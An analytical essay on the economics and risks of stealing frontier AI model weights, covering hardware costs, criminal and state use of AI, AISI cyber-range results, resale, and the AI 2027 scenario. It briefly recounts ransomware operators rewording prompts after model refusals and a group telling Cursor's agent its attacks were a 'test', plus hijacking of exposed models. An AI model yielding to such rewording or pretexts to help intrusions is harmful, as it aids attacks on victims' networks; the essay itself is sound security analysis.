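| Model | Weights | Memory at 4 bits per weight | Hardware with enough memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, smallest version | 7 billion | 4 GB | An ordinary laptop |
| LLaMA, largest version | 65 billion | 33 GB | A laptop with 64 GB |
| miqu | 70 billion | 35 GB | A laptop with 64 GB |
| Example model from the hardware calculations | 1 trillion | 500 GB | Four H200 chips |
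| A larger frontier model | 5 trillion | 2,500 GB | Three servers with eight H200s each |

A laptop with 64 gigabytes of memory can hold at most about 128 billion 4-bit weights, and in November 2026 Willison was using his to run a Qwen model with only 27 billion. A thief might run the example model on a server with at least 600 gigabytes of ordinary memory. With 4-bit weights, the server would read 25 gigabytes for each token. If its memory delivered 400 gigabytes a second, the server could generate at most 16 tokens a second for one user, which would be slow but usable for occasional questions.

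LLaMA spread quickly partly because thousands of strangers could test it and share their fixes. A group that kept a stolen model secret would have to solve any technical problems alone. The leaks are therefore a good guide to what happens when someone publishes a small model, but they probably make a large model stolen and kept secret look easier to exploit than it would be.

### Which models criminals use

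Most of the well-documented criminal cases involve models run by someone other than the criminals. *Exposed Infrastructure Reveals How Ransomware Affiliates Used AI Agents to Execute Intrusions* (The Hacker News, October 2026) described files that the security company SOCRadar had found on an exposed server. A Russian-speaking operator was working with affiliates of two ransomware groups, INC and The Gentlemen, and had targeted an estimated 62 organisations. Commercial models on the routing service OpenRouter carried out the intrusions, while a person reviewed each step. The logs contained 8,257 messages from 133 sessions. When a model refused a request, the operator reworded it instead of switching to another model.

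Another Russian-speaking ransomware group, Aurora, used Cursor's commercial programming agent in attacks on seven companies, as IBTimes UK's *Russian-Speaking Hackers Told Cursor AI It Was a 'Test'* (2026) reports.

Many criminals don't pay the full price for this access. LB.ua's *FT* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a *Financial Times* report, describes underground sellers who offer access to models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI at discounts of up to 97 per cent. Some promise a free replacement if the developer blocks the account. Sophos found sellers offering access to several models at once as a cheap option for buyers with few resources.

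Others hijack AI systems that companies have left unprotected. The security company Symantec set up a decoy system of this kind and received more than 127,000 requests. One came from an attack program built to have the decoy's model plan break-ins for up to 100,000 steps without human approval. Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (2026) reports Symantec's view that hijacking appeals to attackers because the victim pays for the computing, and the attackers stay anonymous and don't risk account bans.

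Some services that advertise their own criminal AI model are relabelled commercial products. The seller of Xanthorox described it as a "bespoke, privacy preserving self-hosted AI" for writing malware and phishing messages. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) found that Xanthorox ran on several companies' models, including Google's Gemini. Google shut down the accounts involved.

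Malware can use remote models too. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (November 2025) reported that attackers had started using AI-enabled malware in real operations. Ankura (2026) describes a later program, ClosedQuorum, that queries Gemini, DeepSeek, Qwen and Mistral models about what to do next and follows the majority. The sample contained only placeholder account keys, and researchers hadn't seen it in full use.

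### Why criminals rarely seem to run large models themselves

Cost is an obvious reason. A subscription to the best commercial models costs up to $200 a month, which a 97 per cent discount would bring down to $6. Renting a server that could run a large model costs about $12,000 a month. The server would avoid the subscription's usage limits, but a group that needs a few hours of help each week has no reason to pay for that.

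Judging by the ransomware logs, at least some criminals could manage with their own hardware. If each of the 8,257 messages contained 1,000 tokens of new text, the total was about 8 million tokens, which the five-session server from the hardware calculations could generate in about 15 hours. At 5,000 tokens per message, it would need about three days. One rented server with an open-weight model would therefore have had enough capacity, if the model was good enough and someone could keep it running.

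Google Threat Intelligence Group concluded that criminals "struggle to develop custom models" and therefore rely on established ones. But running a model that somebody else has trained is far easier than developing one. According to LB.ua, criminal and state-linked groups have broken into companies' cloud servers and installed their own AI models there. These groups evidently know how to set up a model, but the article doesn't give the models' sizes, and a small model would be much easier to run than a frontier model.

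Investigators are also more likely to notice criminals who use models on other people's servers. Google can see how its customers use Gemini, and Symantec's decoy attracted only people who were looking for a model to hijack. A group that downloads an open-weight model and runs it on a private server leaves no record of its use with any AI company. Self-hosting could therefore be fairly common among criminals without appearing in these reports.

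Ransomware groups with a steady income probably use AI companies' services instead of running their own models mainly because it is convenient, while the smallest groups may lack the money or skill to run their own. Their current habits are a poor guide to what they would do with a stolen frontier model. A group would have good reason to rent a server to run the stolen model if it were much better at hacking than anything on sale, or if AI companies became much better at stopping misuse.

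### Attacks that need only a few sessions

Some serious harms require very little computing power, which is the main objection to ranking attackers by how much of it they have. A model might need only a few long conversations to advise someone on making a dangerous weapon, although that person would still need materials and laboratory skills. A single piece of software can also do widespread damage. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* of May 2026 describes criminals' plan to attack many targets at once by exploiting a previously unknown flaw in a popular administration tool. Google was highly confident that an AI model had helped the criminals find the flaw and write the exploit, and thought that its own discovery of the plan may have prevented the attack.

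The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, has measured how far a model can get in a simulated attack. One of its test ranges, "The Last Ones", imitates a company network that takes 32 steps to seize completely, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts, each limited to 100 million tokens. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts. The newer version also completed a second range in 3 of 10 attempts, which the earlier version had failed to complete.

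AISI published costs only for older models. Bowley writes in *AI “Watershed Moment” or expensive pen tester?* that the best attempt by Claude Opus 4.6 completed 22 of the 32 steps, used 100 million tokens, took around 10 hours and cost about $80. That is 80 cents per million tokens, so low that nearly all the tokens must have come from a cache. Mythos Preview costs five times as much per token, so a similar attempt would cost about $400.

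A thief with the weights would pay for chips instead. The table assumes that the stolen model is as capable as Mythos Preview, that an attempt also takes 10 hours on the thief's hardware, and that the thief runs five attempts at once. Anthropic hasn't disclosed the model's size, so the table covers two possible sizes.

| How the attacker runs the model | One attempt | One success, at 3 in 10 | One success, at 6 in 10 |
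|---|---|---|---|
| Through the developer's service | $400 | $1,300 | $670 |
| 1 trillion weights, on one rented H200 server | $33 | $110 | $55 |
| 5 trillion weights, on three to five rented H200 servers | $98 to $164 | $330 to $550 | $160 to $270 |

Even if the true costs were ten times higher, a small criminal group could afford them. Setting up the model would probably cost more than using it, since an experienced team might need days or weeks to get it running. On computing power alone, the objection is right, and a ranking by number of chips would greatly underestimate such a group.

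But the simulated network was much easier to attack than most real ones. The model started with access to the network, nobody was defending it, and there was no penalty for setting off alarms. On a real network, a failed attempt might alert the victim, so the attacker couldn't simply keep trying until one succeeded. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended company networks, but AISI couldn't say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

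Harder targets may also require more computing power. AISI's results kept improving up to the 100-million-token limit and would probably have improved beyond it. Willison (2026), in *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now*, relays Drew Breunig's conclusion that defenders must use more tokens finding flaws than attackers use exploiting them. If Breunig is right, a bank could use more tokens than a criminal with one server, but perhaps not more than a state with thousands of chips. A company that hadn't updated its software for a year would be vulnerable to both attackers.

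For these small-scale attacks, stolen weights are valuable to a criminal only if they provide something that a cheap hijacked account doesn't, as they could if the developer had restricted the model's hacking abilities or hadn't released it. Open-weight models may eventually offer similar abilities without a theft, though AISI cautioned in July 2026 that they might not repeat Mythos Preview's sudden improvement.

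### Extortion, publication and resale

A thief who can't run the model could demand money from the developer. Criminals have already attacked AI models for ransom. *JadePuffer Returns With Ransomware Designed to Wipe AI Models* (Mascellino, July 2026) reported that a group called JadePuffer was using a program designed to destroy a victim's model files. *Месяцы обучения — и $500000 на восстановление* (Antipov, 2026) put a victim's losses at months of training and $500,000 for recovery.

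A thief with a copy of a frontier developer's weights could threaten to publish them unless the developer paid. The thief wouldn't need any AI chips to do this. A developer with good backups would lose little if its files were destroyed, but backups offer no protection against publication. The developer might still refuse to pay, because the thief could never prove that every copy was gone.

Some thieves might publish the weights without asking for money. Banerjee, in *Why Steal Model Weights?*, suggests that activists who believe in open AI could do this for ideological reasons. He thinks a state is unlikely to do so because the developer could identify its model, for example with a secret phrase that triggers a particular response, and the theft would then become a diplomatic problem. If a small group published a frontier model, every state-backed lab could download it. The consequences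 would then depend much more on the abilities of those who downloaded it than on the thief's.

Banerjee doubts that anyone could profit from selling public access to a stolen model. He argues that a state such as Russia has too few chips to match the developer's prices. If the stolen model was unreleased and unusually good value, he expects the developer to release it and undercut the thief.

Costs support the first part of his argument. Even a thief who kept one rented server constantly busy would have no price advantage over OpenAI. The thief would also have to compete with underground sellers of hijacked access, who don't pay for chips.

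His assumption about how the developer would respond is less convincing, because a company that had withheld a model as too dangerous could hardly release it to undercut a criminal. There may also be a small market for private, unrestricted models, since Xanthorox's seller claimed to offer one. A service for a few dozen such customers could charge more than OpenAI does, but it would be hard to keep secret, and AI companies or the police could pose as customers.

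The thief could also sell the weights themselves. Banerjee thinks other states might pay over $100 million but doubts the weights are worth that much. He points out that openly released models may be only a few months behind, that the buyer couldn't make money from public access either, and that the buyer would learn little from the weights about how to train a model.

These doubts apply more to some buyers than to others. A state-backed lab would probably want the model for its own researchers, so it wouldn't need to sell access. Banerjee himself expects an unreleased model to be valuable if it speeds up AI research. Good open-weight models would lower the price, but even 1 per cent of $100 million would be a lot of money for a group of five criminals.

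Finding a buyer may be a bigger problem than the price. Only a few organisations could make full use of a frontier model, and some of them might be able to steal it themselves. A buyer could check that the model worked by sending it test questions, but couldn't be sure that the seller wouldn't sell it again. The age of stolen material can also be unclear. When someone offered code from Mistral for sale in September 2026, Amir (2026) noted in *Mistral denies a fresh security breach* that it looked much like code that had leaked in May.

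Criminals do, however, have experience passing stolen goods to people who can make better use of them. In March 2026, a group called TeamPCP hid malicious code in widely used AI software and stole users' passwords and access keys. Google Threat Intelligence Group reports that TeamPCP then made money from these credentials through ransomware and extortion groups. Help Net Security's *Over 575 malicious OpenClaw skills delivered malware to Windows and macOS* (2026) notes that espionage groups may also use access that someone else has stolen. A hacker who has dealt with such groups might know whom to approach with a stolen frontier model.

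### North Korea, Iran and Russia

The documented uses of AI by government hackers in North Korea, Iran and Russia are fairly ordinary. Most of the evidence below comes from Google, which can see how these hackers use Gemini.

| Country | Documented use |
|---|---|
| North Korea | One group researched defence companies, their job roles and salaries so that its members could pose as recruiters. Another sent thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known software flaws and test ways of exploiting them. |
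| Iran | The group APT42 looked up email addresses, invented suitable identities for approaching its targets, translated messages and developed hacking tools. |
| Russia | Hackers with suspected links to Russia used malware against Ukrainian organisations that a language model had padded with harmless code. A pro-Russian propaganda campaign apparently cloned the voices of real journalists. |

In February 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group called language models essential tools for government hackers but had not seen any of these hackers achieve a breakthrough that fundamentally changed the threat. It also saw no direct attacks on frontier models during 2025 by the government hackers and propagandists it tracks, though it could easily have missed attacks by the most capable of them.

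None of these cases shows North Korea, Iran or Russia running a large model. But Google can detect the use of Gemini much more easily than the use of a model on a private server in Moscow or Pyongyang. Google didn't identify the model that wrote the padding for the Russian malware, and an open-weight model could easily have written it.

Hackers may use American services because they lack chips, but they may also simply prefer the best model they can get without having to maintain it. Chinese government hackers pool accounts for Gemini, Claude and OpenAI's models, according to Google Threat Intelligence Group, even though China has AI chips equivalent to more than a million H100s. The only case in which LB.ua links a particular country's spies to running models on hijacked servers also involves a Chinese group.

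North Korea could afford a small system of its own if it could get the chips despite sanctions. The five-session server would cost about $144,000 a year, less than 0.04 per cent of the lower estimate of what the country invests in cyber operations.

Government hackers also have more reason than most criminals to keep their prompts private, because an intelligence service that uses Gemini risks revealing its targets to an American company. In one case, Google saw an unidentified group use Gemini to search for particular email accounts and soon afterwards send phishing messages to all of them. Hackers can already avoid this exposure by using open-weight models, so those who still use Gemini presumably consider it better or more convenient. A stolen frontier model would offer both privacy and high quality, which could make it valuable to a weaker state even if only a few dozen people ever used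 it.

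## Scenarios and a worked comparison of one theft in four hands

A weaker state could benefit from a stolen model even if only a few dozen people used it, while a large laboratory could run many thousands of copies. Experts disagree about which use is more worrying. They rely on reasoning, polls and fictional scenarios, but some of their assumptions can be checked against evidence about chips, engineering and open-weight models.

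### Greenblatt on rivals with equal models

In *DeepSeek’s success isn’t much of an update on a smaller US-China gap* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research argued that if very powerful AI arrives soon, American companies won't have the security to keep it from China. He considered three stages:

- **AI that speeds up the labour of AI research tenfold.** Greenblatt expected companies to be at or below RAND's security level 3 at this point, so a state that wanted the model could easily steal it.
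- **AI that outperforms top human experts.** Security might have reached level 4, but he still thought a theft likely.
- **AI far beyond human ability.** He expected security to be good enough by then, partly because AI systems would help to provide it.

Greenblatt expected the United States to do the same if Chinese companies took the lead and stopped publishing their models. Both countries would then have similar models and differ mainly in computing power, adaptation time and how effectively they used the AI. He considered computing power the most important, because the AI can help with the other two. A stolen model can write serving code, for example, but it can't quickly produce more chips.

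He concluded that export controls matter a great deal and should cover chips for inference as well as for large training runs. By that reasoning, the United States made a mistake when it let Nvidia sell China the H20, which is good at inference.

Greenblatt's ranking makes sense for two rivals that already serve frontier models. Their adaptation times might differ by weeks, while one could have several times as many chips as the other. The ranking is less relevant to a criminal group that might never get the model running.

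### The theft in AI 2027

AI 2027 is a fictional scenario that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published in April 2025. It follows OpenBrain, the leading American AI company, and DeepCent, its Chinese rival. In mid-2026 China has about 12 per cent of the world's AI computing power, and DeepCent is about six months behind OpenBrain. Stealing OpenBrain's model Agent-1 would speed up Chinese research by nearly 50 per cent, but China's leaders wonder whether to wait for a better model, since they may get only one chance to steal one.

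In the AI 2027 scenario, Chinese spies steal Agent-2 in February 2027 from OpenBrain, a fictional American company that has kept the model private. Agent-2 triples the speed at which OpenBrain improves its methods for designing and training models. DeepCent, OpenBrain's Chinese rival, can't use Agent-2 well at first because it has about half of OpenBrain's computing power, and its chips are worse on average and of several types that are hard to combine. After about a month, DeepCent uses its chips almost as efficiently as OpenBrain uses its own, because Agent-2 does much of the engineering.

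A month is short, given that Huawei and DeepSeek spent months preparing DeepSeek V4 for Huawei's chips, even though DeepSeek had designed the model. The scenario's timing is plausible only if Agent-2 is much better at engineering than the AI systems available for that work.

China doesn't steal OpenBrain's later models. Agent-3 takes up about 10 terabytes, and OpenBrain limits how fast data can leave its data centres, so copying the file would take more than three months. American intelligence agencies are confident they would notice preparations for a larger operation. A spy keeps passing on research secrets for some months, and by the autumn DeepCent is two months behind.

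*Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the scenario, estimates how many times faster AI makes each company's algorithmic progress.

| Date | OpenBrain | DeepCent | OpenBrain's figure divided by DeepCent's |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2026 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| April 2027, two months after the theft | 5 | 4 | 1.25 |
| August 2027 | 25 | 10 | 2.5 |
| December 2027 | 1,000 | 200 | 5 |

The theft keeps DeepCent close to OpenBrain for a few months. OpenBrain then moves further ahead with its newer models and greater computing power. Dean gave no figures for a world without the theft, so the table can't show how much of DeepCent's progress came from the stolen model.

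The scenario probably gives China too many chips. It puts 2 million H100e, 40 per cent of China's AI computing power, in one development zone by February 2027, which implies a national total of 5 million. China had about 1.8 million on its territory at the end of 2025. Grunewald expected it to add 800,000 in 2026, which would bring the total to about 2.6 million, roughly half the scenario's figure. The zone would have about 25 times the computing power that Huawei's Horinger data centre had in August 2026.

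Dean's security forecast has held up better. He expected the leading American company to be slightly above level 3 in December 2026, and the *Financial Times* reported that month that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or below level 3. He also cited a poll from a 2024 workshop on AI security, in which 21 of 27 participants agreed that a state would most likely steal frontier weights from an American company before 2030, and two disagreed. People who attend such workshops may be more worried about theft than other experts.

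The AI Futures Project stressed that its scenario's forecasts became much less certain after 2026, and in July 2025 it pushed back its median date for an AI that matches the best human programmers by 1.5 years. The group's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* includes a similar theft of Agent-2, but it isn't independent support.

### Nevo on misuse, and where the three views conflict

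Sella Nevo, the first author of the RAND study, was more concerned about harm than about competition between states. In his 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, he said "almost nothing" would stop someone who had the weights from misusing the model. He called the cost of inference negligible and considered lacking the architecture and needing expertise minor obstacles compared with training a model.

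Nevo and Greenblatt seem to contradict each other about computing power because they have different uses in mind. A thief who wants advice on making a weapon needs a few long conversations, while a state that wants to overtake a rival's research needs as many copies of the model as it can run. Nevo describes the other obstacles as minor, which fits an experienced AI company much better than five criminals, who might need months to get a large model working properly, if they managed it at all.

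They differ more clearly over how quickly a stolen model loses its value. In August 2024, before DeepSeek released R1, Nevo accepted that ageing matters for competition between countries, but thought a theft might still put the thief years ahead of where they would otherwise have been. That estimate now looks too high for a model the developer has released, because the best open-weight models are only months behind.

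Nevo didn't think it mattered for catastrophic misuse whether the developer had a better model a few months later, and he is right that the stolen model remains as capable as before. But it no longer adds to the danger once anyone can download an equally capable model.

*AI 2027* and Greenblatt also disagree about how many models a rival would steal. In *AI 2027*, DeepCent steals one model and gradually falls behind again. Greenblatt expected thefts to continue until AI far surpassed human experts, which would keep the rivals' models roughly equal for longer. If developers can fit the same abilities into smaller files, limits on outgoing data will protect the weights less, and Greenblatt's version will be more likely.

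### A simple formula

The following formula is only an illustration, but it helps to compare what different thieves could gain:

**value = copies run × advantage per copy × share used productively × (useful life − adaptation time)**

- **Copies run** is the average number of agents working at once. It depends mainly on the thief's chips.
- **Advantage per copy** is how much more useful work the stolen model does than the best model the thief could otherwise run on the same chips. An advantage of 0.2 means 20 per cent more.
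- **Share used productively** is the fraction of this work that the thief has a use for and can check. An idle server lowers it, and so does a shortage of people who can judge the results.
- **Useful life** is the number of months between the theft and the arrival of an equally good alternative.
- **Adaptation time** is also in months. If it exceeds the useful life, the value is zero.

The result is in agent-months. One agent-month is the work that one copy of the alternative model does in a month. A thief might run 1,000 copies with an advantage of 0.2 and use half of their work. If the model is useful for six months and the thief spends one of them adapting it, the gain is 1,000 × 0.2 × 0.5 × 5 = 500 agent-months.

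The formula treats the advantage as constant until it disappears, but alternatives improve gradually, which hurts slow thieves most. If the model has a useful life of four months, a thief who takes two months to adapt it gets half of what an immediate start would bring under the formula, but only a quarter if the advantage shrinks steadily to zero over the four months.

Where one success is enough to cause serious harm, the relevant measure is the chance of succeeding at least once, not the total work done. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* independent attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Claude Mythos Preview took over AISI's simulated company network in 3 of 10 attempts. At that rate, five attempts would give an 83 per cent chance of success and ten would give 97 per cent. A thousand copies would hardly improve on that, so a criminal group with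 one server could be almost as dangerous to that network as a state with a large data centre.

Real attempts are rarely independent, because a defender who notices one may block the next. But Nevo is still right on the main point that the number of chips is a poor measure of the danger for harms of this kind.

### How long a stolen model stays ahead

Open-weight models limit how long a released model is worth stealing. In May 2026 Epoch AI used an index that combines many tests to estimate that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January. The average gap in scores was 8 points, about the same as the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which came out more than eight months apart. A stolen model might therefore remain clearly better than open-weight models for longer than four months.

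The lag seems somewhat longer for hacking. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, estimated the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. On short tasks that tested particular skills, the Chinese model GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months earlier. On simulated attacks against whole networks, it matched a model released almost seven months earlier. AISI considered the second result weaker evidence because it came from fewer tests.

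Other estimates are similar. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports a Lyptus Research study that found a lag of 5.7 months. Epoch AI's list of its studies, *Open-weight models*, includes an October 2026 estimate of six to seven months for hacking. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* puts China's best models about six and a half months behind American ones across dozens of tests of all kinds.

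Public tests may make open-weight models look better than they are. *How far behind are open models*, by the people who run the WeirdML test, compares public and private tests and concludes that the public ones understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. A four-month gap could then be nearly eight months. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models, although it was probably the best open-weight model for hacking when it came out.

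Four to seven months is therefore a reasonable assumption for the useful life of a model stolen on the day of its release. A thief who takes it three months later has one to four months left and might not finish adapting it in time.

### One released model in four hands

The table applies the formula to the example model with 1 trillion weights. It assumes that all four thieves steal the model on its release day and would otherwise use the best open-weight model.

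| | State-backed lab | Rival firm | Weaker state | Criminal group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies run | 25,000 to 125,000 | 700 to 7,000 | 100 to 2,800 | 5 to 40 |
| Advantage per copy (assumed) | 0.1 to 0.3 | 0.1 to 0.3 | 0.1 to 0.3 | 0.1 to 0.3 |
| Share used productively (assumed) | 0.5 to 0.8 | 0.3 to 0.6 | 0.1 to 0.4 | 0.05 to 0.3 |
| Useful life in months | 4 to 7 | 4 to 7 | 4 to 7 | 4 to 7 |
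| Adaptation time in months (assumed) | 0.5 to 2 | 0.5 to 2 | 1 to 3 | 1 to 4 or more |
| **Value in agent-months** | **2,500 to 195,000** | **42 to 8,200** | **1 to 2,000** | **0 to 22** |
| Equivalent in chip rent | $3 million to $210 million | $45,000 to $9 million | $1,000 to $2 million | Up to $23,000 |
| Term with the greatest effect | Copies run | Copies run | Copies run | Time left after adaptation |

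The numbers of copies are calculated from the chips each thief might have, at the benchmark rate of 1.4 agents per H200. The lab has 18,000 to 90,000 H100e, depending on whether it sets aside a tenth or half of its chips. The firm is assumed to spare 500 to 5,000 H200s. The weaker state has between nine servers and 2,000 chips, the size of a large grey-market order, and the criminal group rents one to four servers. A real frontier model might need ten or more times as many chips per agent, which would lower all four counts by about the same factor.

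The advantage of 10 to 30 per cent is a guess about typical work. The research firm SemiAnalysis judged GLM-5.3 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 capable of many of the same programming and agent tasks as closed models (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, 2026). On those tasks the advantage might be close to zero, while on the hardest tasks it could be far greater than 30 per cent.

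The chip rent is what a thief would pay to run enough extra copies of the open-weight model to do the same amount of work, at about $1,070 per agent-month on rented H200s. The rent understates the value of a model that can solve problems no number of weaker copies could.

The low end of each range combines all the lowest assumptions and the high end combines all the highest, so the true values would probably be nearer the middle. Still, at the top of the ranges, the lab gains about 9,000 times as much as the criminal group. The number of copies accounts for a factor of about 3,100, and the productive share accounts for most of the rest. This supports Greenblatt's emphasis on computing power, at least for uses where more work is better.

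For the **state-backed lab**, the result depends mostly on how many chips its managers or its government are willing to divert from other work, and then on how long the lab takes to adapt the model. If the model stays useful for four months, adapting it in two months instead of two weeks would lose the lab more than 40 per cent of the value.

The number of copies the **weaker state** could run has the widest range, because one successful purchase of chips could increase its capacity many times over. It would also struggle to find productive work for thousands of agents. It might be able to supervise only a few hundred that translate intercepted messages or look for software flaws, so the last thousand chips would probably add less than the first hundred.

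The **criminal group** gains only if it can get the model working before an equally good one is free to download. If the group needs four months to do this and a free equivalent comes out four months after the theft, it gains nothing. Criminals can also buy hijacked access to released models very cheaply, so a stolen copy offers them almost no advantage unless the developer has restricted the abilities they want.

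### The rival firm's legal risk

A **rival firm** could probably run far more copies of the stolen model than it would risk running. Serving the model to customers would bring in the most money, but people who know the original could recognize it. Using it only internally is safer, though any engineer who works on it could reveal the theft.

Outsiders have already caught AI companies using competitors' models. A user spotted Kimi's name in the identifier of Cursor's Composer 2, although Cursor's use of Kimi was lawful. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that the three US agencies publicly accused six Chinese companies of extracting abilities from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok through distillation. Distillation is easier to detect than the use of stolen weights, because the developer can see suspicious accounts on its own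 service. But the accusations show that governments are willing to name companies.

Weight theft could bring criminal charges, as Linwei Ding's conviction for stealing Google's trade secrets suggests. The rival firm might also face a lawsuit, an order to delete everything it had built with the model, and the loss of customers and investors. If all this would cost the firm $100 million and the chance of discovery is 10 per cent (both numbers are invented), the expected loss is $10 million, more than the highest value in the rival firm's column of the table. A large firm could lose much more than $100 million.

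A respectable firm has even less reason to steal the model if it can subscribe to the released version, because theft would add little beyond the full scores for every possible next token and unlimited output for distillation. A firm whose government protected it from foreign courts would face much lower legal risk, and its position would be closer to that of a state-backed lab.

### An unreleased model that automates research

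The comparison changes if the stolen model is still private and can do much of the work of AI research. Nobody can subscribe to it, hijack an account or distill its answers, so each thief's best alternative is much worse. Its useful life is also likely to be longer, because estimates of the open-weight lag start on the day a closed model is released. If the developer would have kept the model private for another six months, a useful life of four to seven months becomes ten to thirteen, provided open-weight developers don't speed up.

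A state-backed lab would gain the most, because it could use the stolen model to improve its own models. Suppose AI already makes the lab's algorithmic progress 1.5 times as fast as it would be without AI, and the stolen model raises this to 3 times. In five months, the lab would make as much progress as it would in 15 months without AI, instead of 7.5. Each improvement could also speed up later research, which this calculation doesn't include.

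These numbers come from *AI 2027*, in which Agent-2 triples OpenBrain's pace of progress and OpenBrain has twice as much computing power as DeepCent. A lab with fewer chips would run fewer copies and fewer experiments, so its progress would speed up less. Because the victim would also keep improving its model, the lab could gain months of progress and still fall further behind.

The other thieves would find the ability to automate AI research harder to use. A rival firm could keep the model inside its research department, where customers would never see it, although sudden progress might look suspicious. In *AI 2027*, Russian spies routinely steal research secrets from American companies, but the secrets aren't very useful because Russia has no major AI project. A weaker state with stolen weights would have the same problem. A criminal group would have no AI research to automate and would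 do better to sell the model.

An unreleased model may have other abilities that are valuable even with few copies. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026) reports that US officials said OpenAI and Anthropic had developed software that could break certain encryption standards. Newsit's *OpenAI και Anthropic* reports that the NSA warned that undisclosed discoveries by AI companies seriously threatened encryption, though American authorities said the danger was neither immediate nor general.

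Intelligence services may already be storing encrypted messages in the hope of reading them later. A weaker state with such an archive could benefit greatly from a model that found a mathematical method for breaking the encryption, even if the state could run only ten copies of the model. But it might not need the weights, because the finished software or a description of the method would be far smaller and easier to use.

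### What defenders should plan for

If most of the value goes to users with many chips, defenders should plan mainly against state-backed labs. Developers would then need security beyond level 3. Brianna Rosen, the former White House official, told the *Financial Times* that such security means isolating systems from outside networks, controlling suppliers more tightly and giving fewer employees access. According to *The Free Press Journal*, these measures could slow the companies' own research. Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, said the companies could do much more and should be required to.

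Governments could also reduce what a state gains after a successful theft. Controls on inference chips limit how many copies of the model the state can run. Keeping serving code and internal documents separate from the weights means the state takes longer to adapt the model. Neither measure does much against someone who needs only a few long conversations with the model.

Other defenders would argue for protecting the weights against every thief, because a thief can pass them on. By the formula, a criminal group gains at most 22 agent-months from the released model. But if the weights have a 1 per cent chance of reaching a state-backed lab, and the lab gains the minimum of 2,500 agent-months, the lab's expected gain is 25 agent-months. The possibility of resale can therefore matter more than the group's own use of the model.

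This argument is weaker for released models, because a stolen copy may lose its value before the group finds a buyer. The lab's minimum assumes that the model is useful for four months and takes two months to adapt, so a two-month search for a buyer would use up the remaining time. An unreleased model stays valuable long enough for the group to find a buyer. If someone publishes the weights instead, every capable user gets them at once.

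The two approaches overlap, since defences that stop a state's hackers will usually stop criminals too. They conflict mainly when a company has to decide what to fix first. Present defences may already be effective against cybercriminals but not against states, so further spending on security would do most good against states. The exception is an insider who publishes the weights out of conviction, who needs neither a state's hackers nor any chips. That is a good reason to restrict employees' access early.

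Keeping weights secure also protects against AI-driven hacking for only a limited time. In June 2026 the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, called for urgent action on AI-driven attacks. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) interpreted this as a sign that the agencies no longer thought powerful hacking abilities could be confined to well-meaning users. According to Epoch AI, by October the open-weight model GLM-5.3 could turn published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users received the updates, for roughly $1,000 each.

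AISI describes the lag between closed and open-weight models as time for defenders to prepare. A company that uses those months to fix its software becomes safer from attacks that use either stolen or freely available models. Defences against biological weapons take longer to build, so if a model could seriously help someone make one, its weights are worth protecting from even the smallest thief.
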